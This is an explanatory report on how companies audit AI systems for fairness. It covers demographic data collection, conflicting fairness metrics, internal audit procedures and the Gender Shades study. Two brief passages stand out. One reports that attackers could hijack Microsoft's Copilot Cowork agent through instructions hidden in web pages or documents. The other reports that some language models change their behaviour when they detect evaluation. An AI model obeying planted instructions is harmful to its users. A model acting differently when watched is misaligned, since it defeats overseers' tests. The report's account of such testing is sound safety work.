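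Companies with clear legal rules found it easier to act. US lenders must collect demographic data for mortgages but can rarely do so for other credit, where some estimate a customer's race from surname and address. The engineers never see these estimates. A separate compliance team tests each finished model and sends it back if it discriminates. This separation makes it harder for engineers to design a model around the test, but they also learn little about how their model affects people.

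In hiring, US employers collect gender and race on official forms, and developers often use the "80% rule". Under this rule of thumb, a result is suspect if one group's selection rate (the share of its members that the system selects) is below 80% of the highest group's. The CV tool in the first section's example shortlisted 50% of one group and 32% of the other. The second rate is 64% of the first, so the tool fails the test even though it treated equally qualified people alike.

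Even when they have data, developers have to decide which groups to compare. Five characteristics with four options each produce 1,024 combinations, many with too few people for reliable statistics. Some interviewees tested a group they thought important, and the policy team then asked why, since no company policy covered it. A substantial minority had shelved work for this reason.

When the data exist, they can reveal problems outside the algorithm. One healthcare organisation found that its model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for people who spoke English as a second language. Part of the cause was a lack of Spanish-language information about sepsis, which the organisation could fix without changing the model.

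Andrus and colleagues doubt that people will give their demographic data honestly to a company they distrust, and think that hasty collection could make a system look fair without addressing the discrimination behind it. They therefore do not conclude that companies should simply collect more. Their interviews were done by 2020, mostly in the US, so they are better evidence of why companies avoid collecting these data than of how many still avoid it.

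### What PAI asks at each step

PAI's answer is its demographic data guidelines, which PAI first presented in a blog post in May 2024. The guidelines use a CV-screening company as their own example. It could survey applicants but offer only two genders, reuse the answers to target job advertisements, or leak them. The guidelines therefore divide a fairness test into phases, and for each phase the Partnership on AI separates baseline requirements from recommended practices. These are some of them:

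| Phase | Baseline requirement | Recommended practice |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Learn about affected communities indirectly, for example from published research | Let those communities help design the test and contest whether the system should exist |
| Consent | Explain what data the company wants and why, and let people refuse | Let people withdraw at any point |
| Collection | Let people choose more than one identity | Add interviews and open-ended questions |
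| Pre-processing | Estimate people's identities only as a last resort | Interview groups too small to analyse without exposing individuals |
| Analysis | Keep to the purpose people agreed to, and make the analysis reproducible | Test combinations of characteristics |
| Fixing bias and sharing results | Work to reduce any bias, and publish the results | Stop the system if the bias cannot be fixed |
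| Removal | Destroy every copy once the agreed use is over | Check that the sample is still representative after deletions |

An eighth part, on documentation, runs through all the phases.

The recommended practices, in the right-hand column, would burden a company most. A developer can meet the baseline for planning without speaking to anyone the system affects, and the baseline for fixing bias by trying and failing to fix it. Only the recommended practices include abandoning the product if that attempt fails.

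PAI wants people to describe their own identities, because estimates can misclassify them. It accepts that this takes more time and money and produces smaller datasets, since people can refuse. Groups that have been harmed by past data collection may refuse more often, and so be missing from the test meant to protect them. PAI recommends going back to these groups to find out what is wrong with the consent process. It also says its advice suits systems that stay fixed after release better than those that keep learning.

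The Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* (2025) covers the wider task of consulting the public. PAI developed it over two years, after publishing a draft for comment, and breaks the task into five steps with questions for each:

- Incentives and risks: who sets the goals, and will participants benefit if the product makes money?
- Key actors: who chooses the participants, and do the participants know how?
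- Organisational capacity: is there money for interpreters, childcare and follow-up, and can people take part without signing a non-disclosure agreement?
- Relationship: can participants withdraw their contributions, change the process or veto the product?
- Assessment: can participants correct the company's interpretation of what they said, and will they hear what it did with their advice?

An online version gives more specific advice for different purposes. For tests that look for risks and failures, the Partnership on AI suggests recruiting people who openly criticise the company, protecting them as whistleblowers, and letting developers return to earlier stages to fix any problems found. The Partnership describes the online version as an aid to brainstorming rather than a definitive checklist.

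The questions are good, but a company could answer no to all of them and still have used the guidance. The Partnership on AI acknowledges that the company can end a consultation whenever it likes and keeps control of the information, while participants may have little say over how it uses what they tell it. It also warns that companies have used public consultation to "ethics-wash" their products, and that participants can feel pressure to agree.

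Experts, many of them from industry, wrote the guidance. In *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, Park lists task force members from IBM, Google, Apple, Intel and eBay alongside academics and campaigners. Park acknowledges that all of them worked professionally in technology, unlike many of the people companies would consult. Their experience probably makes the advice more practical, and may also explain why the guidance presents a veto for participants as a question rather than a requirement.

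### One system, four metrics

A developer who has the data and the consent can use three measures from the CV example, besides the selection rate, to describe how a system that flags people treats a group. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who truly belong to the class the system is meant to detect. The true positive rate is the share of people in that class whom the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of people outside that class whom it flags.

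A hypothetical court tool flags defendants who are predicted to miss their hearings. It scores 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B. Without the tool, 500 people in group A and 200 in group B would miss their hearings. The tool's precision and true positive rate are both 80% in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would miss the hearing | 500 | 200 |
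| Would attend | 500 | 800 |
| Flagged, would miss it | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged, would attend | 100 | 40 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The tool correctly flags 80% of the 500 people in group A who would miss their hearings, which is 400. These 400 must make up 80% of everyone it flags in that group, so it flags 500 people, 100 of them wrongly. Those 100 are 20% of the 500 who would have attended. In group B the tool flags 200 people, 160 of them correctly, so it wrongly flags 40 of the 800 who would have attended, or 5%. A defendant who would have attended is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B.

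The developer has not made a mistake here. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these quantities depend on one another:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

FPR is the false positive rate, PPV is precision and TPR is the true positive rate. The base rate, p, is the share of the group that truly belongs to the flagged class, here 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B.

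The formula follows from counting. In a group of N people, p × N belong to the class, and the tool correctly flags TPR × p × N of them. For every correct flag, it makes (1−PPV)/PPV false ones. At 80% precision that is 0.2/0.8, or one false flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying this ratio by the number of correct flags gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1−p) × N people outside the class gives the false positive rate.

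For group A the formula gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B it gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. If both groups have the same precision and true positive rate, the last two terms are identical and only p/(1−p) can differ. Different base rates must then produce different false positive rates, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly.

The developer could, for instance, make the false positive rates equal by having the tool wrongly flag another 120 people in group B, which would raise that group's rate to 20%. Like the CV tool, it would then satisfy equalized odds but not predictive parity, and nobody in group A would be better off.

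Changing the threshold for one group is a less crude method. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. With a threshold of 0.50 for both, their false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 for the group with the lower base rate raises its false positive rate to 26.9%. But the system then treats people with the same estimated risk differently depending on their group, which many would also call unfair.

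This conflict was behind the best-known dispute about fairness metrics. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used data from Broward County, Florida, to examine COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to be rated high risk. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that the tool satisfied predictive parity, meaning that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

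Chouldechova found that 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants. With these base rates, equal precision and equal true positive rates for both groups would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The formula takes the base rates as given, but if the records count arrests, and police arrest one group more readily, part of the difference may come from policing.

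### Who chooses the metric?

If the developer of the court tool published only its precision and true positive rate, the tool would look perfectly fair. As with the CV tool, the choice of metric can determine whether the tool passes, and in an internal audit the company makes that choice without having to falsify anything.

The Partnership on AI lets developers choose how to test for fairness. Its 2019 report describes three methods that might suit a court. The first balances false positive rates across groups, the second makes each score mean the same probability for every group, and the third allows only those causal links between variables that the developer considers legitimate. The report explains that no tool can fully satisfy all three and that there is no "one-size-fits-all solution". It suggests comparing several methods and advises against tools with extreme disparities in either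 false positive rates or the reliability of scores. But it does not define "extreme", so a developer cannot tell whether false positive rates of 20% for one group and 5% for another are acceptable.

The names of the metrics can also confuse developers. PAI calls balanced false positive rates "equal opportunity", while the *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) uses that term for equal true positive rates. The two definitions agree if a positive result in the review's definition means being judged safe to release, but not if it means being flagged.

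The demographic data guidelines explicitly leave out techniques for measuring fairness. The Partnership on AI instead asks companies to "co-define" fairness with the people whose data they use, and to publish the definition. Co-defining fairness would reduce the company's control over the definition if those people had real power over the decision. Publishing the definition also helps, but it does not reveal which other metrics the company tried and rejected.

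There are good reasons not to prescribe one metric, since different errors matter in different settings. A false flag might put an innocent person in jail, while a false positive from the CV tool only gives an unqualified applicant an interview. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates suit hiring or university admissions but are hard to justify for predicting crime.

A fixed target can also reward the wrong behaviour. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a group's false positive rate falls if more people who will not reoffend enter the pool, because the same number of false positives becomes a smaller share. Suppose police brought another 500 such people from group A to court and the tool flagged none of them. The group's false positive rate would halve to 10%, but the same 100 people would still be wrongly flagged and 500 more would have been arrested.

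*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) goes further and argues that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness. Its example is a tool that predicts whether people are tall. Since more men than women are tall, a well-calibrated tool will wrongly flag a larger share of the men who are not tall than of the women who are not. That does not make a given score less reliable for a man, and it is hard to see how the tool discriminates against men. The argument is weaker for courts, where unequal treatment may have helped create the difference in base rates.

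The case for prescribing a metric is that it takes the choice away from the company being tested, which has the most to gain, and makes results comparable across companies. In the launch post for its data guidelines, *Prioritizing Equity in Algorithmic Systems through Inclusive Data Guidelines*, PAI says that organisations often have to invent their own fairness tests because they lack formal rules. The practitioners Andrus and colleagues interviewed were more confident about fixing bias in fields with an established standard, such as the 80% rule in hiring. But PAI warns that this rule can miss harm to small minorities. The rule also doesn't account for whether the people selected were qualified.

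A better rule might prescribe what companies must report and let them choose the metric. For each group, a company would publish how many people the system flagged correctly, flagged wrongly, passed correctly and passed wrongly. Anyone could then calculate all four rates, and the company could still argue for the one it thinks matters most. PAI's guidelines do not require companies to publish these counts. Very small groups would need some privacy protection. The accuracy of the counts would also depend on how well someone judges who belongs to the flagged class. For the CV tool, that means deciding who is qualified, and if the company's own recruiters decide, their prejudices will affect the test as well as the tool.

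## How does a large company audit its own system?

A large company usually has its own employees review an AI system before release, using rules the company wrote. These reviewers can inspect data and code that outsiders never see, and they can ask for changes before the system harms anyone. But they normally only advise the executives who decide whether to release it. Companies that publish the number of reviews seldom publish how many products the reviewers stopped.

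### A published procedure in five stages

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest public description of such an audit. Inioluwa Deborah Raji was then a fellow at PAI, and the other eight authors worked at Google. In their procedure, a dedicated team of employees audits a product while colleagues are still building it. The team judges the product against the company's own AI principles because there is no more formal and universal standard. Raji and her colleagues call the work "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and they want it to slow developers down.

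The audit has five stages:

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask what the product is for and whom it could affect | The product team's requirements and statement of principles; the auditors' ethical review and social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them and start listing possible failures | A map of the people involved, a system overview and interview findings |
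| Artifact collection | Check that the necessary records exist | The auditors' checklist; the product team's model cards and datasheets |
| Testing | Try to make the product fail | Test results and a chart of ethical risks |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and plan repairs | A repair plan by auditors and engineers together, a file of the product's design history, and the auditors' final report |

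The paper illustrates these stages with an invented consultancy, Company X. One of its clients rents out photo booths and wants a camera that takes the picture when it detects a smile. Another wants a tool for screening possible cases of child abuse.

During scoping, the auditors look for similar products and ask what went wrong with them, but hardly examine the system itself. An ethics board reviews the proposal. Raji and colleagues want this review to include independent experts and people from marginalized groups, since developers may not notice their own assumptions. The photo booth looks harmless at this point because the worst likely outcome is a dissatisfied customer.

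During mapping, the auditors interview the people who made the decisions. An engineer's choice of dataset may be sensible on its own but cause trouble when combined with a colleague's choice of model. The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing the ways a product could fail and what would happen next. The booth could fail to recognise the smiles of some autistic people, or exclude people whose culture expects a serious face in photographs.

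The auditors then collect the records. The booth's model was trained on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and the datasheet shows that 77.8% of the people in it are 45 or younger. The collection is also heavily skewed by skin colour. According to the model card, someone could misuse the system by treating a smile as proof that a person is happy. If a record is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or make the product team write it. Raji and colleagues advise against yes/no questions in checklists because people answer them without thinking. Many of the questions in ABOUT ML are yes/no questions.

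The auditors test the booth with photographs that are likely to confuse it. They find it works less well for groups that are rare in the data, which conflicts with Company X's principle of non-discrimination. The booth also handles images of faces, which puts the privacy principle at risk.

### Ranking failures and stopping a launch

The auditors rank each possible failure by combining its likelihood and severity. They estimate likelihood from how often the failure occurred in their tests, and severity from the impact assessment and the interviews. They then rate each risk high, mid or low, and put failures that are both likely and dangerous first.

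Raji and colleagues give no formula for harder cases, where auditors must compare a frequent but minor harm with a rare but severe one. The booth might often miss an autistic customer's smile, which would lose the customer only a photograph, while the child abuse tool might overlook a child in danger only rarely, but that child could die. The auditors have to judge how far severity outweighs rarity, so a product team that wants a low rating has room to argue for one.

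In the last stage, the auditors and engineers agree on fixes to the booth. They could retrain the model with more pictures of under-represented groups, and leave the automatic camera off until a customer turns it on. The booth could also display a notice about how the company stores the photographs. Company X could then approve the booth. The child abuse tool is harder to fix, since false alarms can separate families and missed cases can leave children in danger. The company might suspend or cancel that project.

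The auditors present their findings to the company's leaders and the product team. The audit can "inform" a decision to abandon the product, but the auditors do not make that decision. Raji and colleagues do not set a level of risk that would automatically stop a launch. They expect engineers to ask how similar a system's results for different groups have to be, but they leave the answer to future work. They also leave open how a company should choose which systems to audit. A company could therefore complete every stage of an audit and still release a product that its auditors think is unfair, or it could choose not to audit the product at all.

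Both clients are fictional, so the paper shows how an audit would work but not how well it works. As evidence, the authors cite older industries, such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, where internal audits have helped to control risks. But they acknowledge that companies in those industries also face other required checks.

### Reviews at Microsoft, IBM and Google

Three founding members of PAI have described how they review their own systems: Microsoft in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), IBM in a history of its ethics board (2024), and Google in its *Progress Report* (2026).

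| | Microsoft | IBM | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | The product team answers factual questions, and software assigns the requirements | An ethics representative in the business unit assesses the proposal | Staff test the product against Google's policies |
| Further review | Office of Responsible AI, for "sensitive uses" | A central ethics board | Google DeepMind's launch forum for models; expert reviews and other forums for applications |
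| Senior oversight | A council that the company's president and chief technology officer lead | A committee of senior executives | Company leaders and directors advise on long-term risks |
| Published volume | 450+ sensitive-use reviews and nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews in a year | No number of reviews | 350+ exercises by one team that attacks Google's systems to find flaws |

Microsoft has just rewritten its internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, which dates from 2019. Each team must identify, measure and reduce its product's risks before a release review. The people who want to release the product therefore supply the facts that decide how closely others will examine it. Microsoft has added quality controls to this step, which may catch some wrong answers.

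The team also carries out an impact assessment. In its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary disclosure scheme, Microsoft divides the uses that need attention into three types:

- Restricted uses: the Office of Responsible AI limits how the company may develop or deploy the system.
- Sensitive uses: the system could have a significant effect on people or society, so the team has to notify the Office and take extra steps.
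- Unsupported uses: people might foreseeably use the system in this way, but the team did not design or test it for that.

A use counts as sensitive if it could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A CV-screening tool would probably qualify, since it affects who gets a job.

Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends emails and arranges meetings for office workers, went through a sensitive-use review because it can act on a user's behalf. The reviewers worked with Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's systems to find flaws. One of the main risks they identified was that an attacker could take control of the agent by hiding instructions in a web page or document. The product team then ran tests and added safeguards. Cowork now needs the user's permission before it sends or changes anything, and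 it refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance. Microsoft gave it to a limited group of customers in March 2026 and released it generally in June.

At IBM, the ethics representatives, called Focal Points, ask what data a system uses, who will use it and where, and whether someone could later use it to cause harm. They can set conditions or refer the case to the ethics board, which IBM has since renamed the Responsible Technology Board. The board includes privacy and research staff, as well as the general manager responsible for IBM's data and AI software products. Her knowledge of the products must be useful, but her division's results depend on releasing them.

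Google states clearly which forum approves its models but gives less detail about how that forum decides. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies, recommended that Google DeepMind establish "clear decision-making authority", appoint an executive risk officer and add an independent audit. It also recommended that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override its internal Safety Advisory Group. A review body with the formal power to reject a product may still be unable to stop it if executives can overrule the decision.

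### What the published numbers leave out

Microsoft's sensitive-use team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, and nearly a quarter of them came between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of that year's cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous features. Nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were for healthcare and the life sciences.

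Microsoft breaks the cases down by technology and industry, but doesn't show how many proposals the reviewers approved unchanged, altered, delayed or refused. The detailed case studies are all about products that Microsoft later released. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* also emphasized coverage. Microsoft reported, for example, that it had reviewed every release in its Phi family of models.

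Microsoft's new Standard bars its teams from deploying another company's AI application for a use in a restricted category. Several years earlier, Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported the company's claim that it had declined to build some AI applications. A list of refusals would be more informative than this claim, but the number alone would be hard to interpret. A low number could mean that reviewers are too lenient or that product teams have learned to drop bad ideas before the review.

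IBM publishes even less about its reviews. The governance table in IBM's *Data and Policies* for 2025 has one entry, the number of countries where IBM operates. On the same page, IBM reports 55 recordable workplace injuries, and it hired an outside firm to check some of its greenhouse gas figures. It publishes no similar count of problems or outside check for its AI reviews.

The number of tests is also a poor substitute for results. Microsoft's own researchers found that common measures of red-team success, and tests in which one AI system judges another, can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. Google's 350 exercises show that its staff put in considerable effort, but not how many serious problems they found or whether anyone fixed them before launch.

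### Did PAI shape these procedures?

The best-documented link between PAI and company auditing is the 2020 paper, which Raji worked on as a PAI fellow alongside Google employees. The paper includes a note that it should not be taken as the official position of PAI or its partners. Two of the Google co-authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had left the company by early 2021 after disputes with its management. Before the 2020 paper, they had led the papers that introduced datasheets and model cards, and ABOUT ML took many of its questions from those papers. The influence of company researchers on PAI is therefore at least as clear as PAI's influence on them.

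PAI's pilots are also direct evidence of its contact with companies. Intuit tested ABOUT ML with PAI's help, but that work covered record-keeping, not release decisions. Google DeepMind adopted PAI's advice on data labelling, which concerned the treatment of labellers.

There is no documented link between PAI's guidance and the release reviews at Microsoft, IBM or Google. Microsoft organises its procedure around the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite the Standard, and Microsoft's account of the rewrite does not mention PAI. IBM mentions PAI once in the history of its ethics board, as an organisation it co-founded in 2016. Google attributes its approach to its own AI Principles.

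The procedures resemble PAI's advice in places. Microsoft publishes model cards and asks its teams to consider unsuitable uses, as ABOUT ML recommends. But companies and PAI drew on the same research, so they could have arrived at similar practices separately. Employees who attended PAI's working groups may also have brought ideas back to their companies, but that would leave little public trace, and PAI can't claim credit for it without better evidence.

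### What insiders can do that outsiders cannot

An auditor's findings depend heavily on access. Akula and Garibay (2021), in *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms*, distinguish seven levels. Here they are with examples of what an auditor could check in the CV tool:

| Level | What the auditor has | Example check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Process | Checklists and information about development, but no direct access to the system | Did the team follow its own procedure? |
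| 2. Model | The ability to run the system on invented inputs | Does changing the name on a CV change the score? |
| 3. Input | The real inputs as well | What share of each group does the tool shortlist? |
| 4. Output | The true results as well | What is each group's false positive rate? |
| 5. Parameter control | The ability to change settings and retrain the model | Do small changes alter who gets shortlisted? |
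| 6. Learning objective | Knowledge of what the developers trained the model to optimise | Did the model learn to imitate recruiters? |
| 7. White-box | Everything, including the model's design | Which part of the system causes the problem? |

Someone who tests a released product from outside usually has the second level of access. They can run the experiment with paired CVs, which can provide good evidence of discrimination, but they can't calculate how often the tool wrongly shortlists real applicants because they don't know who applied or who was qualified. An employee with the fourth level can calculate all the fairness metrics in the CV example.

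Akula and Garibay think the seventh level best suits internal auditors or in-house consultants, since it requires the company to share so much. But they consider the sixth level sufficient for automated audits by insiders or outsiders. A company could therefore give an outside auditor most of what its own auditors see.

Employees can also test things that never reach the public. When Microsoft built MAI-Image-1, which generates pictures from written descriptions, its staff first tested the model without safety filters. They then switched the filters on and looked for what still got through. In a separate child safety check, they found that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce a picture of children, even though the user had not mentioned any. The team made the system stricter and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures. An outsider could have found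 this problem only after release, when other people could find it too.

Internal auditors can also investigate why a system has a fault. If they find that the CV tool favours younger applicants, they can interview the engineer who chose the data and read the messages in which colleagues discussed it. According to Raji and colleagues, that access lets auditors trace a fault to the company's working methods and recommend changes that would also affect its next product.

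Outside researchers still find flaws that a company's own staff miss. Researchers outside Microsoft discovered that someone could use its Copilot assistant to open files without leaving the usual entry in a customer's activity log. Microsoft then searched more than 90 million security records from another system and found no evidence that anyone had harmed a customer this way. Only Microsoft could search those records, so the public has to trust its answer.

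Neither kind of auditor can assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. Microsoft's researchers found that some language models change their behaviour when they detect that someone is evaluating them. Testing before release is therefore valuable but incomplete, and Microsoft also monitors its products afterwards.

### The three lines model

Access helps an auditor find a problem, but the auditor also needs to be able to report it to someone with the power to act. Many companies organise this with the "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, promotes. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applies it to AI companies:

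- First line: product teams build the system and manage its risks.
- Second line: risk, legal and compliance staff help the product teams and challenge their decisions.
- Third line: internal auditors check the work of both and report directly to the board of directors.

Here, "internal audit" means a specific department that is independent of management. In the rest of the literature on AI, the term covers any audit by employees. The department could use a procedure like the one by Raji and colleagues, but so could a compliance team that answers to the chief executive.

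The difference matters because most directors work part-time and depend for information about the company on the same executives they are supposed to oversee. According to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), the chief risk officer tells the board how large the company's risks are, while the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. Suppose the CV company's compliance team finds that the tool disadvantages older women, and the chief executive wants to release it anyway. The compliance team may have no one else to appeal to, but the head of internal audit can take the finding to the board, which can overrule or even replace the chief executive.

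By this standard, the best-known AI review bodies belong mostly to the second line. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and IBM's Responsible Technology Board both help product teams comply with the rules, and senior executives oversee both programmes. Microsoft's responsible AI leaders also meet regularly with a committee of the board of directors. These meetings give directors more information, but it comes from the people who run the programme and have some reason to describe it favourably.

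In 2022, Schuett found that the big technology companies had internal audit departments, but thought those departments often neglected the risks of AI to society. Medium-sized research labs usually had no such department, though some may have created one since.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares staffing the third line with employees, an outside firm or a mixture of the two. Employees pose less risk to the company's secrets but may be less independent than an outside firm, which increases the number of people who could leak or steal sensitive information. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixture, in which an employee leads the department, brings in outside specialists and controls what each of them can see.

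They also think such a department should audit more than the model. An audit of the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it goes out of date quickly because people keep finding new ways around the model's safeguards. An audit of the company's decision-making, such as who can override a safety committee, stays useful for longer and costs less. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that AI companies' existing outside assessments cover this kind of decision-making.

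It isn't certain how well the three lines work in any industry. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit on its own is a little better. In one survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, audited business units appeared to become less risky than unaudited ones, though this finding rests on managers' perceptions. Other studies associate internal audit with stronger controls and better detection of fraud.

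Critics of the model point out that each line can assume another line will catch the problem. The second line may not realise that it sees only what product teams choose to show it. People in other industries also complain that internal auditors step in too late, or side with the managers they are supposed to check. Schuett attributes these faults to how companies apply the model, not to the model itself. That may be right, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has applied it well.

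Even a well-run third line gives an auditor independence only within the company. It protects the auditor from the product manager and, to a large extent, from the chief executive. But the auditor still works for the company that sells the product and reports to directors who are responsible for that company's success. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest" with the people they audit. The auditor's report also goes to the board, so a job applicant the CV tool rejected would not normally see it.

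## Why is a company that audits itself in a conflict of interest, and does it show?

A company that audits its own system gains from a favourable verdict and controls most of the decisions that produce one. This conflict of interest exists however honest the auditors are. There is good evidence that outsiders find serious faults in products already on sale, and that companies can repair them quickly once the public knows. There is much less evidence on how often companies conceal faults they know about, because outsiders rarely learn of those cases.

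### Five decisions in the company's hands

When the CV company audits its screening tool, it decides what to examine, which measure to use, which data to test on, what to publish and what to fix. At each point it can make a defensible choice that also makes the audit's result more favorable.

| Decision | A choice that helps the company |
|---|---|
| What to examine | Audit the model but not how employers use its scores |
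| Which measure | Report equalized odds, which the tool passes, and not selection rates, which it fails |
| Which data | Test on office jobs, for which the tool has the most training data |
| What to publish | Give results for sex and for age, but not for the two combined |
| What to fix | Repair the cheapest faults and list the rest as "known limitations" |

A company can improve its odds further by trying several fairness metrics and choosing which to report after seeing the results. Suppose it tries five, and the tool has an even chance of passing each one. If the results were independent, the tool would have a 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%, chance of passing at least one. Real metrics overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the company will usually find one worth reporting.

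This can happen without anyone planning it. A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date may sincerely think the metric the tool passes is the more sensible one. Raji and colleagues warn that internal audits can become "simply acts of reputation management", and advise auditors to be mindful of their own biases and the company's. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't change the incentives.

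Outside auditors may also be biased, but toward finding fault, because a researcher who uncovers a scandal gets more attention than one who finds nothing. However, other outsiders can usually repeat a test of a released product, while nobody outside the company can repeat an internal audit without its permission.

### When a repair does not pay

Even if an audit finds every defect, the company may have no financial reason to fix them. Suppose a defect in the CV tool will cost applicants $10 million. The company would bear $2 million of that, for example by paying compensation, so it would lose money by making a $4 million repair.

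Spending $4 million to prevent $10 million of harm would gain society $6 million. The company bears only $2 million of that harm, so it would lose $2 million by fixing the defect. If its managers care only about profit, they won't fix it. Economists call the $8 million of harm that falls on other people an externality.

More generally, let H be the total harm, s the share of it that the company bears, and R the cost of the repair. The repair benefits society if H > R, but the company only if s × H > R. Their interests conflict when R is between s × H and H, here between $2 million and $10 million. A repair that cost $1 million would benefit both.

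The same calculation affects whether the company looks for defects at all. If it would not repair a defect of this kind, an audit would cost money without leading to a repair.

The law can make looking for faults even less attractive because, as practitioners told PAI's researchers, a known but unrepaired fault is evidence for a future claimant. Suppose a company that never looks expects to pay $2 million in damages, and a written record of the defect would add $3 million. A company that finds the defect and ignores it then expects to pay $5 million, so it will pay $4 million for the repair instead, as the law intends. But it would have saved $2 million by never looking. Courts can reduce this incentive by treating a fault that the company should have found like one that it did find.

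### Reputation, liability, customers and professional norms

Defenders of self-auditing can reply that a real company would pay more for leaving a defect in place. These invented figures show how each of their main arguments changes the calculation. The last row is about when the audit takes place.

| What changes | Cost to the company of doing nothing | Cost of repair | Does repair pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
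| Nothing | $2 million | $4 million | No |
| Reputation: a 50% chance of a scandal that costs $6 million | $5 million | $4 million | Yes |
| Liability: courts make the company bear half the harm | $5 million | $4 million | Yes |
| Customers: buyers worth $3 million in profit leave | $5 million | $4 million | Yes |
| Professional norms: staff resign, and replacing them costs $1 million | $3 million | $4 million | No |
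| Early discovery: the audit finds the defect before release | $2 million | $1 million | Yes |

Reputation is a strong motive for companies with famous brands, but in this example the repair is worth its cost only if the chance of a scandal is above one in three. A company that finds the fault first can also protect its reputation by keeping quiet, so the threat of a scandal works best when outsiders can find the fault themselves.

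Liability changes the company's decision once the company has to bear more than 40% of the harm. Few applicants can sue, though, because they seldom learn why a tool rejected them. Customers have more power, but the CV company's customers are employers, who do not bear the applicants' losses. An employer might still insist that the company fix the tool because it fears a discrimination claim or does not want to miss good candidates.

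Professional norms, by contrast, can lead employees to do the right thing even when it harms their own interests. An engineer may refuse to approve a release or may report a problem to a regulator, which also makes a scandal more likely. Unlike doctors and accountants, AI auditors generally have no licence they could lose for breaking professional rules.

These pressures also add up. If reputation, liability, customers and norms each had half the effect shown in the table, doing nothing would cost the company $7 million, well above the cost of the repair. Self-audits can therefore be useful despite the conflict of interest, which is likely to do the most damage where faults are expensive to repair, hurt people who are not customers, and are hard for outsiders to see.

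### Gender Shades

The best-known outside test of commercial AI products found large faults that the sellers had not published. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three products that classify a photographed face as male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (as Face++) sold them as part of larger packages for analysing faces. None of the three companies reported accuracy on existing benchmarks in its documentation.

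Those benchmarks would have been a poor guide anyway. In the two that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. The researchers therefore built a new test set from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist provided the definitive skin type labels on a six-point scale, and the researchers divided the scale into a lighter and a darker half. They then measured how often each product got a person's gender wrong:

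| Error rate, 2017 | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Random guessing would be wrong about half the time, so an error rate of 34.7% is very poor. This isn't visible in the overall figures. Microsoft could truthfully have advertised an accuracy of almost 94%, even though its product misclassified about one in five darker-skinned women. These women made up 21.3% of the test set but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors, depending on the product.

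Image quality was another possible explanation, since the European photographs tended to have higher resolution. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament has members with a wide range of skin types and publishes photographs of comparable quality. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. The researchers could not establish the cause without seeing the training data, but they suggested that darker skin might go together with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in that data.

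The audit was not fully independent, because Gebru was working at Microsoft Research when the paper appeared and Microsoft was one of the three companies audited. Microsoft's product had the lowest overall error rate, but there is no sign that her job influenced the results, which were embarrassing for Microsoft too. The paper describes the method in enough detail for others to repeat it.

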